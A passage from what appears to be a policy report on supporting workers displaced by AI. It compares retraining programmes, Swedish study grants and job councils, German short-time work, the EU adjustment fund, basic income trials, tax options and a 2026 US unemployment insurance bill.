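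Training even a tenth of these 6.1 million people each year would cost about $7.9 billion, or about 16 times what the federal government now spends on training vouchers. This estimate assumes about $13,000 a place, the cost of the programmes in the Anthropic review. Jacobs and Canedy put federal voucher spending at about $500 million a year for 200,000 people, or $2,500 each.

### If there are too few jobs

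A trial compares trained people with untrained people, so it can overstate the benefit to the economy as a whole. Suppose a town has 100 vacancies for pharmacy technicians and 150 suitable applicants. A programme trains 50 of them, and employers hire all 50. The other 100 applicants compete for the remaining 50 jobs. A trial would find that 100% of trainees and 50% of the others had work, a gain of 50 percentage points, even though 100 people would also have had jobs without the programme.

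Retraining adds jobs if employers could not otherwise have filled their vacancies. If 50 vacancies in a town required a certificate that nobody there had, training 50 residents for it would add 50 jobs. The effect of retraining on total employment therefore depends on whether workers lack skills or jobs are scarce. Chetty and colleagues assume that one person's training does not affect anyone else's earnings. This is reasonable for a programme with a few hundred students in a large city, but not for one that retrains a million people.

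Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser, makes a similar distinction in a paper that Work Shift describes. Young workers may lack skills, fail to find employers who want them, cost employers more than they produce, or face too few entry-level jobs. Lipson accepts that training alone cannot make up for a fall in entry-level hiring caused by AI. Jacobs and Canedy also doubt that any retraining programme could overcome a shortage of secure, well-paid work.

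The gains from training may also depend on the job market. Hyman and colleagues found that most of the gains in their first version came from recent years, when employers were short of workers. They think this is because a certificate counts for more when firms have to consider people they would normally pass over. If they are right, training would help least when AI had reduced hiring the most. They acknowledge that an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations found that training and similar programmes worked better in weak job markets. Neither result comes from a period in which demand for human work was falling permanently. In Korinek and Suh's model, no course could restore the trainees' wages under full automation.

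Training can also lead people into jobs that AI affects next. In the first version of Hyman's study, most trainees moved to occupations at least as exposed to AI as the ones they had left. That may have been a good choice in 2015, when AI could do little of the work, and a worse one now. An accountant who retrained as a programmer, for example, would have left one occupation where employers are hiring fewer young people for another. Year Up's graduates kept their gains when they changed jobs, which suggests that the benefits of a good course carry over to other jobs, but their field was still growing at the time.

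The WIOA records run into the AI period, but the trials described here all recruited their participants before ChatGPT was released. A newer scheme gives $1,000 a month to people who are retraining after losing work to AI, according to Moneywise's *A basic income program trial is sending $1,000 each month to people*, so it tests income support more than training. Roodman and Massenkoff recommend quickly expanding a leading programme for one group of workers and rigorously measuring the results. If researchers chose whole towns at random, they could also count the jobs of people who weren't trained, and find out how much of the trainees' gain came from jobs that other workers would otherwise have had.

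## Training and job retention before job loss: Sweden, Germany and the European Union

Most American retraining starts after people have lost their jobs, but some European schemes start while workers are still employed or working out their notice. Nobody knows at that point exactly who will lose a job, so part of the money goes to people who would have managed without it. Economists found a lot of this waste in a Swedish scheme, although they studied its first year, when it was barely working.

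### Sweden: a year of study on most of a salary

In October 2022 Sweden began paying mid-career workers to study for up to 44 weeks. The scheme was part of a bargain between employers and unions that also gave employers more freedom to choose whom they dismiss in a round of layoffs. A government agency, CSN, runs it alongside ordinary student finance. CSN's *Student finance for transition and retraining* sets out the rules for 2026:

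- Applicants can receive the full 44 weeks from the year they turn 27 to the year they turn 61.
- They must have worked for eight of the past 14 years and for 12 of the past 24 months. The act behind the scheme, *SFS 2022:856* (2022), requires an average of at least 16 hours a week.
- The course must strengthen their position in the labour market. CSN normally refuses courses for occupations with many applicants per job, and training that the employer ought to provide.

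The state pays a grant of 80% of former pay, up to 5,773 kronor a week (a euro is worth roughly 11 kronor), and offers a loan on top. Workers covered by the main private-sector collective agreements can get more. A top-up brought their total to 80% of monthly pay up to 32,542 kronor and 65% of pay between that and about 66,500 kronor, according to Fredriksson and Seim (2024) in *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet?*.

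The table applies these rules to an insurance clerk who earns 40,000 kronor a month and studies full time for 44 weeks. That salary is slightly above the 2025 average for people on the scheme, about 37,400 kronor. All figures are before tax, and the top-up uses the thresholds that Fredriksson and Seim give.

| Income over 44 weeks | Kronor | Share of salary | Of which loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, if the clerk keeps working | 406,000 | 100% | – |
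| State grant | 254,000 | 63% | – |
| State grant and maximum loan | 350,000 | 86% | 96,000 |
| State grant and top-up | 314,000 | 77% | – |
| Ordinary student finance, with loan | 150,000 | 37% | 104,000 |

With the top-up, the clerk gives up about 92,000 kronor to retrain for a year and owes nothing afterwards. On ordinary student finance, the clerk would lose 256,000 kronor in income over the same year and owe 104,000. The displaced American accountant who studied for two years gave up $100,000 and received no grant.

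The grant is still too small for many people to live on. Half of those on the scheme borrowed in 2025, according to CSN's *Studiestödet 2025* (2026), although the government had expected about 35% to do so.

### A scheme short of staff

The scheme supported 20,917 people in 2025, about 0.4% of Swedes in work. Funding did not limit that number. CSN's *Budgetunderlag 2027–2029*, the agency's budget request, forecasts that it will spend 3.2 billion kronor on the scheme in 2026, out of 7.3 billion available.

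There are too few staff to process applications because most of the work has to be done by hand. *Omställningsstudiestödet* (Hjortsberg, 2025), a study for the research institute Ratio, attributes the long delays of the early years to little time to prepare, missing computer systems, complicated rules and many applications from people who did not qualify. Extra money for administration shortened the queue in 2025, and most applicants now get an answer before their course starts.

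The government did not make that extra money permanent, so CSN has cut the number of caseworkers. It expects the queue to grow again from late 2026, and forecasts that by 2029 the number of recipients will fall to 11,000 and spending to 1.5 billion kronor. To prevent this, it has asked for another 30 million kronor a year, less than 1% of what it expects to spend in 2026. American states had the same trouble with Trade Adjustment Assistance in the 1980s, when they could not hire permanent advisers. A government that prepares help in advance also has to keep paying the staff who deliver it, even in years when few people need it.

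### How much of the money is wasted

Fredriksson and Seim studied applicants aged 30 to 55 in the first two rounds, in autumn 2022 and spring 2023. CSN approved about 29% of them. Approved and refused applicants had earned similar amounts beforehand, so Fredriksson and Seim could compare what the two groups did next. If the grant had persuaded people to study, more of the approved applicants should have stopped working when term began, but the share with any earnings changed similarly in both groups. They conclude that the grant mainly paid for studies that people would have taken up anyway.

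The delays weaken this conclusion. Applicants who had no answer by September had to decide whether to start the course without knowing if they would get a grant. If the hope of a grant persuaded people to enrol, it would have persuaded those CSN later refused as well as those it approved, and the two groups would look alike even though the scheme had changed what both did. Hjortsberg argues that a fair evaluation is possible only once people get their answers before term starts, which he expected from 2025. The finding is a good reason to suspect waste, but it cannot show how much there is now.

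The evidence that people in the occupations most at risk from AI apply less often is harder to explain away. The average chance of applying was about 0.4%, and the chance was 0.7 percentage points lower in the most at-risk occupations than in the least at-risk ones. Fredriksson and Seim ranked the occupations with a 2018 measure based on patents, so the ranking may not match the jobs that today's AI affects. People with more education also applied more often.

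Among people with the same occupation or level of education, those with a higher personal risk of unemployment were more likely to apply, but CSN was less likely to approve them. An applicant whose estimated risk was 5 percentage points higher had a 12-point lower chance of approval. CSN takes applications in the order they arrive until the money runs out, without giving priority to need.

Employers and unions have disagreed with CSN over what it means to "strengthen" a worker's position. CSN took it to mean improving on the worker's present position, while the employers and unions wanted to leave the choice to the worker. For example, a payroll clerk might want to become a preschool teacher on the same pay. Under CSN's interpretation, the clerk has little to gain if the payroll job looks secure, whereas under the other, the clerk may be wise to leave before the job disappears. A strict test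 saves money but works badly for people who see a threat to their jobs before CSN does.

Sweden has also evaluated shorter training for people in work, funded by the EU's social fund between 2014 and 2020. Ramboll's *Effektutvärdering av Europeiska socialfondens programområde 1 2014–2020* (2025) found that people who took at least four hours of training earned nearly 5,000 kronor a year more in the first years, a gain of about 1%. That is a reasonable return on a few hours, but the money again reached people who needed it least. Svenska ESF-rådet, which manages the fund in Sweden, concluded in a summary on skills training that participants were already in a strong position and recommended more time for each of them.

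### Job security councils

Swedes who receive notice can turn to a job security council, which employers and unions run together. The council for white-collar workers in private companies, TRR, dates from 1974. Others cover manual workers and employees of local government, the state and the Church of Sweden. Employers fund the councils through contributions based on their payroll. A public agency now offers basic help to the self-employed and to people whose employer has no collective agreement.

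Councils provide advisers, career guidance and sometimes courses. They can also certify to CSN that a course would improve a worker's prospects. According to *Student finance for transition and retraining*, a guide from the white-collar union Unionen, people may qualify after losing a job through redundancy or illness, or when a fixed-term contract ends. People who are still employed can also get guidance.

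Redundant workers do not have to show why they lost their jobs. The council treats a claims handler who was replaced by AI the same as one whose employer lost a big client, so it avoids the investigation that delayed or blocked help under Trade Adjustment Assistance. It can also start helping before a worker's pay stops, because Swedish law requires one to six months' notice, depending on length of service. Judging by the American displacement survey, notice achieves little without such help.

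It is hard to tell how much difference the councils make because they are open to nearly everyone covered by a collective agreement who is made redundant, which leaves few similar workers without such help for comparison. A high rate of re-employment among their clients could be due to the councils or to a labour market in which experienced people find work anyway.

### Germany: paying for lost hours

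When orders fall, a German firm can cut everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of its staff. Under this arrangement, called short-time work, the Federal Employment Agency replaces 60% of the net pay that workers lose, or 67% if they have children. The support normally lasts up to 12 months, and the government can extend it to 24 in exceptional conditions.

Suppose a machinery maker employs 100 people who each take home €2,400 a month, and its orders fall by 30%. It could dismiss 30 of them or cut everyone's hours by 30%. If it cuts hours, each worker loses €720 a month, gets €432 of that back from the state and takes home €2,112, or 88% of normal pay. The state pays €43,200 a month, or about €518,000 over a year.

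If orders recover within the year, 30 people avoid a job loss that might have reduced their pay for decades, and the firm keeps its experienced staff. If orders never recover, the state has spent €518,000 to postpone 30 dismissals by a year. During that year, the workers had little reason to look for other jobs, and growing firms nearby may have struggled to recruit.

Giupponi and Landais (2022), in *Subsidizing labour hoarding in recessions*, found both effects in a similar scheme in Italy, using social security records from the Great Recession and rules that made only some firms eligible. An earlier version of the paper reports that short-time work cut hours sharply and kept many more people employed, but that firms with low productivity were especially likely to use it. This does little harm in a brief slump, because few other firms are hiring. When the slump lasts, the scheme keeps workers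 from moving to more productive firms.

According to an article on the study from Bocconi University, the economists' remedy is to make firms pay part of the cost. A firm that expects to need its staff again should be willing to pay, while a firm in permanent decline has less reason to.

German rules allow short-time work only when the loss of work is temporary, and job losses from AI would probably be lasting. A firm that automates its claims department may not be short of orders. Beraja and Zorzi argue for slowing automation because workers need time to change occupation, so delaying job losses could still have some value, but only if workers use the time to prepare.

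Germany introduced a qualification allowance for this purpose in April 2024. It replaces the same 60 or 67% of lost net pay, but for hours that workers spend in training. The employer pays for the course, which must last more than 120 hours, and must have an agreement with its works council or a union. Structural change must also have created a need to retrain at least 20% of the workforce, or 10% in firms with fewer than 250 employees.

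The threshold suits AI poorly, because AI may transform one department and leave the rest of a firm unchanged. An insurer with 1,000 staff would not qualify if AI changed the work of 150 claims handlers, whereas one with 200 staff would qualify if it changed the work of 20. Requiring firms to pay for the course should discourage them from claiming money for training they do not value, much as Giupponi and Landais's co-payment would. But the allowance prepares workers for a future job with the same employer, so it does little for people the firm no longer needs.

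### The European Union's fund for threatened workers

The EU set up the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund in 2006 as its counterpart to Trade Adjustment Assistance, for workers who had lost their jobs because of changes in world trade, and widened it in 2009 to cover the financial crisis. Since 2021 it has covered large restructurings whatever their cause, so a government applying for workers displaced by AI does not have to prove that AI was responsible.

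Until May 2026, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund could help people only after they had lost their jobs. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed that it also help workers facing redundancy. The European Parliament approved the change by 566 votes to 67, and the new rules took effect on 21 May 2026, about 14 months after the proposal (European Parliament, *European Globalisation Adjustment Fund*, 2026). They expire at the end of 2027, about 19 months after taking effect (The Brussels Times, *EU expands globalisation fund to aid workers before redundancies hit*, 2026).

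*Regulation (EU) 2026/1139* (2026) covers workers whose employer has told their representatives in writing that it plans redundancies. At least 200 people in one company and one country must be at risk, with exceptions for small labour markets and small firms. The company asks its government to apply for the funding and must pay the share of the cost that the government would otherwise cover. The funding can pay for training, careers advice, job-search help and mentoring, but not wages, allowances or short-time work.

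The fund's budget is only €35 million a year for the whole EU in 2026 and 2027, according to the law firm Gruia Dufaut (2026). Sweden alone paid about five times that in study grants in 2025. At least 40% of the fund's budget is reserved until the end of June each year for people who have already lost their jobs, which leaves at most €21 million. One company can receive up to €4 million a year in each country, so five companies could use nearly all of the remainder. The €4 million limit is equivalent to €20,000 per worker for a company planning 200 redundancies, and €2,000 per worker for one planning 2,000.

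The procedure is also slow for an emergency fund. A company has 14 weeks after announcing its plans to make a request, its government then has three weeks to submit it, and the European Commission has ten more to assess a complete application. These steps could take 27 weeks before Parliament and the EU's governments decide whether to release the money. The ordinary route takes about as long. When Austria applied on behalf of workers at the motorcycle maker KTM in September 2025, the Commission had until February 2026 to finish its assessment.

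Two rules make the delay less harmful. Workers stay eligible if their jobs end in the meantime, and the fund can repay costs from the day the company starts its programme. A company can therefore start without waiting, but many companies that plan mass redundancies cannot afford to pay first and risk a refusal.

To limit waste, each application must explain why the programme does not replace anything the employer already owes its workers. The Commission will also survey participants, asking about their new jobs and whether they feel more employable. The survey has no comparison group, so it cannot measure how many of them would have found work without the fund.

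### Waste against delay

Whether early training is worth its cost depends largely on how many trainees would otherwise lose their jobs. Davis and von Wachter estimate that American men displaced when unemployment was low lost 1.4 years of pay over the following decades, which would be €56,000 for a worker on €40,000. A €10,000 course that prevented this whole loss, but did nothing for people who would have kept their jobs, would pay for itself only if at least about 18% of trainees would otherwise have been displaced. If it prevented half the loss, the share would have to be about 36%.

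About 1.6% of American workers are displaced in a typical year. Even at four times that rate, offering training to everyone would waste most of the money on people who would have kept their jobs anyway. A scheme would have to target groups with many times the average risk, and measures of AI exposure are not good enough to identify them. Letting workers decide whether to apply has not solved the problem in Sweden, where those in the occupations most at risk from AI applied less often.

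Once an employer has named the people it plans to dismiss, nearly all of them are at risk, so the same course pays for itself if it prevents about a fifth of the loss. These workers also still have an income and colleagues who may know of other jobs. Waiting until they are unemployed uses up the notice period without making it any clearer who is at risk. For people who already have a job, the notice period therefore looks like the best time to start, and it is when support from the Swedish councils and under the new EU rules begins. The advantage is smaller for a worker who needs two years to learn a new occupation, since even six months' notice covers only part of that. Neither the Swedish nor the Italian study compares help that starts before notice with help that starts afterwards, so the value of the extra time is still a guess.

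Advance notice of redundancies does nothing for people whom firms never hire, and the other European schemes do little for them. Sweden's study grant requires eight years of work, and the EU fund requires a list of planned redundancies. Short-time work could make it harder for young people to find a first job, because a firm that keeps all its staff through a slump has fewer vacancies afterwards.

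## Cash payments without a work requirement

Wage insurance depends on a former wage, sectoral training on an employer who is hiring, and study grants on years of past work. A regular cash payment with no conditions would also reach graduates whom no firm has hired, and it would still help if AI left too few jobs. In trials, people who received such payments worked slightly less or about as much as before. Cost is a bigger obstacle than any reduction in work, and it would be harder to meet if workers' share of national income fell.

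### Three kinds of payment

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whatever they earn. A guaranteed minimum tops up low incomes and shrinks as earnings rise. A dividend shares out the returns on something the public owns, so its size depends on those returns and not on what people need. The table shows what one person would receive in a year from a basic income of $1,000 a month, a guaranteed minimum of the same size that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, and the dividend Alaska paid in 2019.

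| Yearly earnings | Basic income | Guaranteed minimum | Alaska's dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $1,606 |
| $10,000 | $12,000 | $7,000 | $1,606 |
| $24,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $1,606 |
| $90,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $1,606 |

The guaranteed minimum costs much less than a basic income, but it discourages work. Someone who moves from no job to one paying $24,000 ends up only $12,000 better off. A basic income doesn't discourage work in this way, although the taxes that pay for it might. Neither would replace much of a professional salary. For the accountant who lost a $90,000 job, $12,000 is 13% of former pay.

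### The trial in Texas and Illinois

The largest American trial gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly funded OpenResearch, the non-profit that ran the study, according to Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here's How People Spend It*. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for work and spending.

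Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in and around Dallas and Chicago, including some rural counties. Their household income in 2019 was at most three times the poverty line and averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%. About 58% had a job at the start. The organisers excluded households that received disability benefits or lived in public housing, so that nobody would lose that support. Payments did not fall if people earned more. The final survey was answered by 96% of participants.

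People who received $1,000 a month worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients' own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower, and household income from other sources fell by about 29 cents for each dollar received. Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, so a typical household lost about $3,300 of other income and had a net gain of about $8,100.

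The employment effect was 2.2 points in the surveys and 6.6 points in employers' records, and the 3.9-point estimate combines the two. Income effects grew over the three years, so a longer programme might have reduced work more.

Most of the extra time went to leisure. Participants stayed out of work 0.8 months longer, on top of an average of 7.8, but their next jobs were no better, and the estimates rule out even small improvements. This does not support the argument, often made by supporters of cash payments, that people with some security can hold out for a better job. Participants were more interested in starting a business but no more likely to do it.

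The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, reported a more hopeful pattern by age in *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*. It found that people in their twenties spent most of the time they took off work on education, and it found no effect on employment among those aged 30 to 40. That would matter for young people shut out of AI-exposed jobs. But Vivalt and colleagues found no significant rise in degrees overall, and most of their subgroup estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from the overall result.

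Recipients spent most of the money on everyday goods and services, and smaller amounts on durable goods and education. They saved little. By the best estimate, they ended the trial with about $1,000 more net debt than the control group, although the plausible range includes a gain.

Recipients' well-being, stress and mental health improved in the first year, but by the second they were back to the control group's level. In a companion paper, *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Sarah Miller and colleagues reported that recipients used more hospital care, but that surveys and blood tests showed no improvement in physical health. This casts some doubt on the idea that lost income explains most of the extra deaths among displaced men in Pennsylvania, but does not refute it, because the participants were young and received the money for only three years.

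### Finland, Germany and Alaska

Three other cases differ in who received the money and for how long.

| Programme | Recipients | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month, in place of basic benefits | About six more days in work over a year |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people living alone | €1,200 a month | None detected |
| Alaska, since 1982 | Nearly all residents | Varies; $1,606 in 2019 | No fall in employment, more part-time work |

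Finland's trial comes closest to the situation of displaced workers because everyone in it was unemployed, but it mostly tested a change of rules. Recipients had about the same income while out of work as before, but they no longer had to look for a job and kept the money if they found one. Kela, the Finnish social insurance agency, could not attribute the six extra days of employment to the payment alone, because in 2018 the government began cutting the benefits of unemployed people who did too little to find work, and this affected the control group more. Recipients reported less stress and more satisfaction with life, but fewer than a third of them answered the survey.

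The German Institute for Economic Research reported in 2025 that people who received payments from Mein Grundeinkommen, an association that campaigns for a basic income, kept working about 40 hours a week, saved more and were more satisfied with their lives. With only 122 recipients and a comparison group of 1,580, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the fall of about 1.4 hours a week in Texas and Illinois. If weekly hours have a standard deviation of about 12, the margin of error is around 2.2 hours either way.

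Alaska pays its dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the payments began. Employment did not fall, and the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Of these cases, only Alaska gave money to a whole population with no end date, so the result includes the jobs created when people spend their dividends locally. But the 2019 dividend was less than a seventh of OpenResearch's annual payment.

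### From a few recipients to a whole country

None of these trials recruited people because technology had taken their jobs. The Finnish participants were already on basic benefits, and the American and German participants were mostly young people with low or middle incomes. A 50-year-old office worker with a mortgage may respond differently to cash payments.

Participants also knew the payments would stop. Few people would give up a career for three years of $1,000 a month, so a permanent payment might reduce work by more. The bias could also run the other way, because people planning to take time off or study could do so while the money lasted. A temporary payment would then reduce work by more than a permanent one.

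The largest gap concerns wages and prices. A thousand recipients across 19 counties cannot change what employers pay or landlords charge. If every adult got the money, employers might have to raise pay for unpleasant jobs, and rents might rise where housing is short. The recipients also paid none of the taxes that a national scheme would need.

Work was also easy to find for most of the American trial, so the researchers counted shorter hours as lost output. If AI made jobs scarce, other people could take up those hours. If 100 recipients each worked 1.4 fewer hours a week, they would free 140 hours, enough for three and a half full-time jobs. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) similarly write in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that policymakers might not mind people working less if there were permanently too few jobs.

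### The cost of paying every adult

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year, or 62% of the $5.2 trillion that the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year. That is about 170 times the rough cost of wage insurance if AI quadrupled job displacement. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying every person, including children, $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, which nearly equals all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

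The gross figure overstates the burden, because most people would both receive the payment and help fund it. Americans spend roughly $21 trillion a year on consumption, so a tax of about 15% on all of it would cover the cost. Someone who bought $40,000 of goods and services would pay $6,000 in tax and receive $12,000. Someone who bought $80,000 would break even, and anyone who bought more would lose money. Actual consumption taxes exempt many purchases, so the rate would have to be higher.

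Replacing existing benefits with a basic income would save money, but mainly by reducing support for poor and elderly people. Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, whose work Dynan and colleagues summarise, found that a basic income would direct a much larger share of support to people without children or disabilities, and to middle-income households. The average Social Security pension is more than $22,500 a year, so a pensioner who received $12,000 instead of that amount would lose nearly half.

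A payment limited to displaced workers would be far cheaper. If ten million people a year lost their jobs, four times the present number, paying each of them $1,000 a month for a year would cost $120 billion, less than 4% of the cost of the universal version. But officials would again have to decide who qualified.

### Revenue when the labour share falls

The federal government taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. Dynan and colleagues estimate what it would collect on extra capital income from AI, starting with two kinds of return:

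- New investments that earn just enough to attract the money face a tax rate of about 10%, because firms can deduct much of what they spend on equipment.
- Profits above that level, and returns on existing assets, face about 28%. A company pays 21% on its profits, and shareholders pay the equivalent of 9% on what is left.

If half the income falls into each group, the average is 19%, and the economists lower it to 15% to allow for evasion. The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% on all their income.

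Suppose the government takes 25% of wages and 15% of capital income. When workers receive $60 of every $100 of national income, it collects $21. If their share falls to $40, it collects $19, while more people need support.

Faster growth could more than make up for this. If national income rose from $100 to $135 while the labour share fell, revenue would rise from $21 to about $25.70. Dynan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their most severe scenario. In it, AI adds one percentage point to yearly productivity growth, unemployment rises by two points, four more people in every hundred leave the labour force, and all the gains go to wealthy owners of capital. Federal debt after 30 years would be about 126% of national output, compared with 175% in official projections without the extra growth. If some of the gains went to highly paid workers, whose income the government taxes more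 heavily, debt would be about 81%.

These figures assume that much public spending grows more slowly than the economy, which past governments have generally not allowed. The revenue problem is therefore smaller than some accounts suggest, but a government could be richer than today and still need new taxes to pay for a basic income.

### Taxes on capital, spending and AI

The simplest way to tax capital more is to raise existing rates on corporate profits, capital gains and top incomes. The government could also end the rule that cancels tax on an asset's gain in value when its owner dies. Higher rates would discourage investment, and some capital would move abroad unless other countries raised their rates too. A wealth tax would reach owners who never sell their shares, but it is unclear whether the Constitution allows the federal government to levy one.

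Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prefer to tax consumption first. A 25% tax on spending takes a fifth of whatever people have to spend, since someone with $100 can buy $80 of goods and pays $20 in tax. It works like a 20% tax on future wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. It does not penalise saving, because someone who waits until the $100 has grown to $200 still loses a fifth. It also taxes income from capital when the owners spend it. Combined with an equal payment to everyone, it would take more from the rich than from the poor.

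A tax on spending would tax retired people again when they spent savings from taxed wages. Owners who spend little of their fortunes would pay little, although those fortunes would still bring them influence. Korinek and Lockwood also foresee a later stage in which AI systems use most resources for purposes other than human consumption. A tax on spending would then miss most of the economy, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems' capital directly, at perhaps 4% a year.

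By the same reasoning, some taxes on AI are useful and others are harmful. A household that subscribes to a chatbot is a final consumer, so taxing the subscription is much like taxing a cinema ticket. A law firm uses the same chatbot to produce its services, so taxing that use would raise costs at one stage of production and discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) only when consumers buy them, and leave taxes on computing hardware and robots mainly for the later stage.

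A levy that exempts firms would raise little. If Americans spent $500 billion a year on AI services and households accounted for a fifth of it, a 20% levy on households would raise at most $20 billion, about 0.6% of the cost of the basic income. A levy on all users would raise up to $100 billion. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that a levy high enough to slow AI would shrink its own tax base, and that one low enough to raise substantial revenue would probably do little to slow AI. The automation tax is meant to correct firms' incentives, so it could succeed while raising almost nothing.

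### Public ownership of AI companies

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper it described as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to CFO Dive, the paper suggested higher taxes on corporate income and the largest capital gains, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", and possibly taxes related to automated labour. It also proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay out its returns. The paper acknowledged that gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", as quoted by The Decoder.

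OpenAI did not specify a tax rate or the size of the fund. Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that critics saw the proposals as cover for avoiding regulation. The proposed taxes would also fall on OpenAI, so the paper is not simply self-serving, but a company gives up very little by vaguely supporting a future tax.

The idea has since moved into politics. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that President Trump planned to discuss public stakes with AI companies, although no legal mechanism existed. By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the Trump administration 5% of its shares, according to *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026).

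A 5% stake in a company valued at $850 billion would be worth $42.5 billion. A fund that paid out 4% of that each year could give every adult about $6.30 a year. With the 50% stake that Senator Bernie Sanders wants, the payment would be about $63. To pay every adult $12,000 a year at the same 4% rate, a fund would need $81 trillion, more than the total value of all companies listed on American stock exchanges at the start of 2026.

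The better argument for a fund is that it works as insurance. Korinek and Lockwood point out that shares in AI companies would pay modest returns if the technology stalled and large ones if it transformed the economy, when wages and the taxes on them would be falling. Dynan and colleagues add that companies try hard to reduce their taxes so they can pay shareholders more, and a government that owned shares would benefit from those efforts. A later government would also find it harder to give up a stake than to cut a tax rate.

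A fund that buys shares at market prices gets less of this protection than one that is given them, because today's prices already include what investors expect from AI. Borrowing to buy them would be a bet with public money. A fund limited to listed companies would also miss the corporate capital in private firms, which has risen from 8% of the total in 2000 to 19%. A government that owned a large part of OpenAI would lose money whenever it regulated the company strictly.

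### Whether money can replace a job

Many people object that work gives them purpose, status and company as well as pay. In a survey of 12,000 Americans cited by Dynan and colleagues, 67% thought a future in which robots did most jobs would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. When asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39% chose a public job for anyone who wanted one and 31% chose a universal payment.

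Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested this with Rohingya refugees, giving some of them paid work and others only cash. Paid work improved psychological well-being more than cash alone, and two thirds of those employed were willing to go on working for a time without pay. A refugee camp offers few other ways to spend the day, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. The result is consistent with the American trial, in which cash had stopped making people feel better by the second year.

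One reply is that unemployment hurts partly because society expects people of working age to have a job. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job did not. Retirement gave the unemployed no work, but it freed them from that expectation. If joblessness became common, the expectation might weaken, though probably too late to help the first people displaced.

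Supporters also answer that people who receive a basic income could still work, including in low-paid or voluntary roles they value. That helps only if such work is available. Sperling's public jobs would guarantee work, but at $75,000 each they cost more than six times as much per person as a $12,000 payment. Some people who want a job would also be unable to do the care and teaching work he has in mind, and they would still need an income.

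## Unemployment insurance that expands automatically: the 2026 Senate bill

A basic income costs trillions of dollars a year because it pays everyone. Unemployment insurance (UI) pays only people who are out of work, and a laid-off worker does not have to show whether AI, imports or bad management caused the layoff. UI is also permanent law, whereas Trade Adjustment Assistance ended when Congress failed to renew it. But some states pay very little, most unemployed people receive nothing, and the extra weeks of benefits meant for recessions usually come late. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a bill to address these problems before AI causes large job losses.

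### How benefits work now

Federal law sets the outline of unemployment insurance, and each state decides most of the details. A worker laid off through no fault of their own applies to the state, which checks their earnings over a "base period", usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. If they earned enough, the state typically pays about half their former wage, up to a weekly maximum. In 2025 the maximum was $235 in Mississippi, $275 in Florida and more than $1,100 in Washington state. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks. About a dozen stop sooner, and Florida stops after 12 weeks when unemployment is low.

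These rules exclude most self-employed people, people who quit without a reason the state accepts, and anyone with too short a work history. Graduates who have not found a first job have no earnings to count, so they get nothing. Someone who starts a first job in April and is laid off in August can also be excluded, because the usual base period leaves out those months. In 2025 only about a quarter of unemployed Americans were drawing regular benefits at any one time.

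### Why the extra weeks come late

Congress created Extended Benefits in 1970 to make unemployment payments last longer automatically when unemployment is high. The programme normally adds 13 weeks, or half the worker's regular weeks if that is less, so a Floridian with 12 regular weeks gets six more.

A state must start paying extended benefits when its insured unemployment rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. The insured rate counts only people drawing regular benefits, as a share of insured jobs. Suppose a state has 5 million insured jobs and 400,000 unemployed people, of whom 100,000 draw regular benefits. Its total unemployment rate is about 7%, but its insured rate is 2%, far below the 5% threshold. Strict limits on regular benefits therefore also make it harder for a state's workers to get extended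 benefits.

Because the trigger compares a state's insured unemployment rate with earlier years, the extension can end during a long slump even if no jobs have come back. A rate that stays at 5.5% for three years, for example, is no longer 120% of its past level. States may adopt a more sensitive trigger, based on total unemployment of 6.5%, but many have not, partly because they normally pay half the cost of the extension.

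Congress has therefore passed temporary extensions of unemployment benefits in most recessions. In the recession that began in December 2007, it passed an emergency programme in June 2008. Many states began paying Extended Benefits only after Congress agreed in February 2009 to cover the whole cost. Congress let the emergency programme lapse at the end of 2013, when unemployment was still 6.7%, and about 1.3 million people lost their benefits at once.

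### What the bill would change

The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set national minimums that every state had to meet by January 2028:

- Benefits would last at least 26 weeks.
- The weekly payment would be at least 75% of the worker's average weekly pay in their best quarter, up to the state's maximum.
- That maximum would be at least two thirds of the state's average weekly wage.
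- States would have to count the most recent completed quarter for anyone who would otherwise fail to qualify, which would help the recruit laid off in August.

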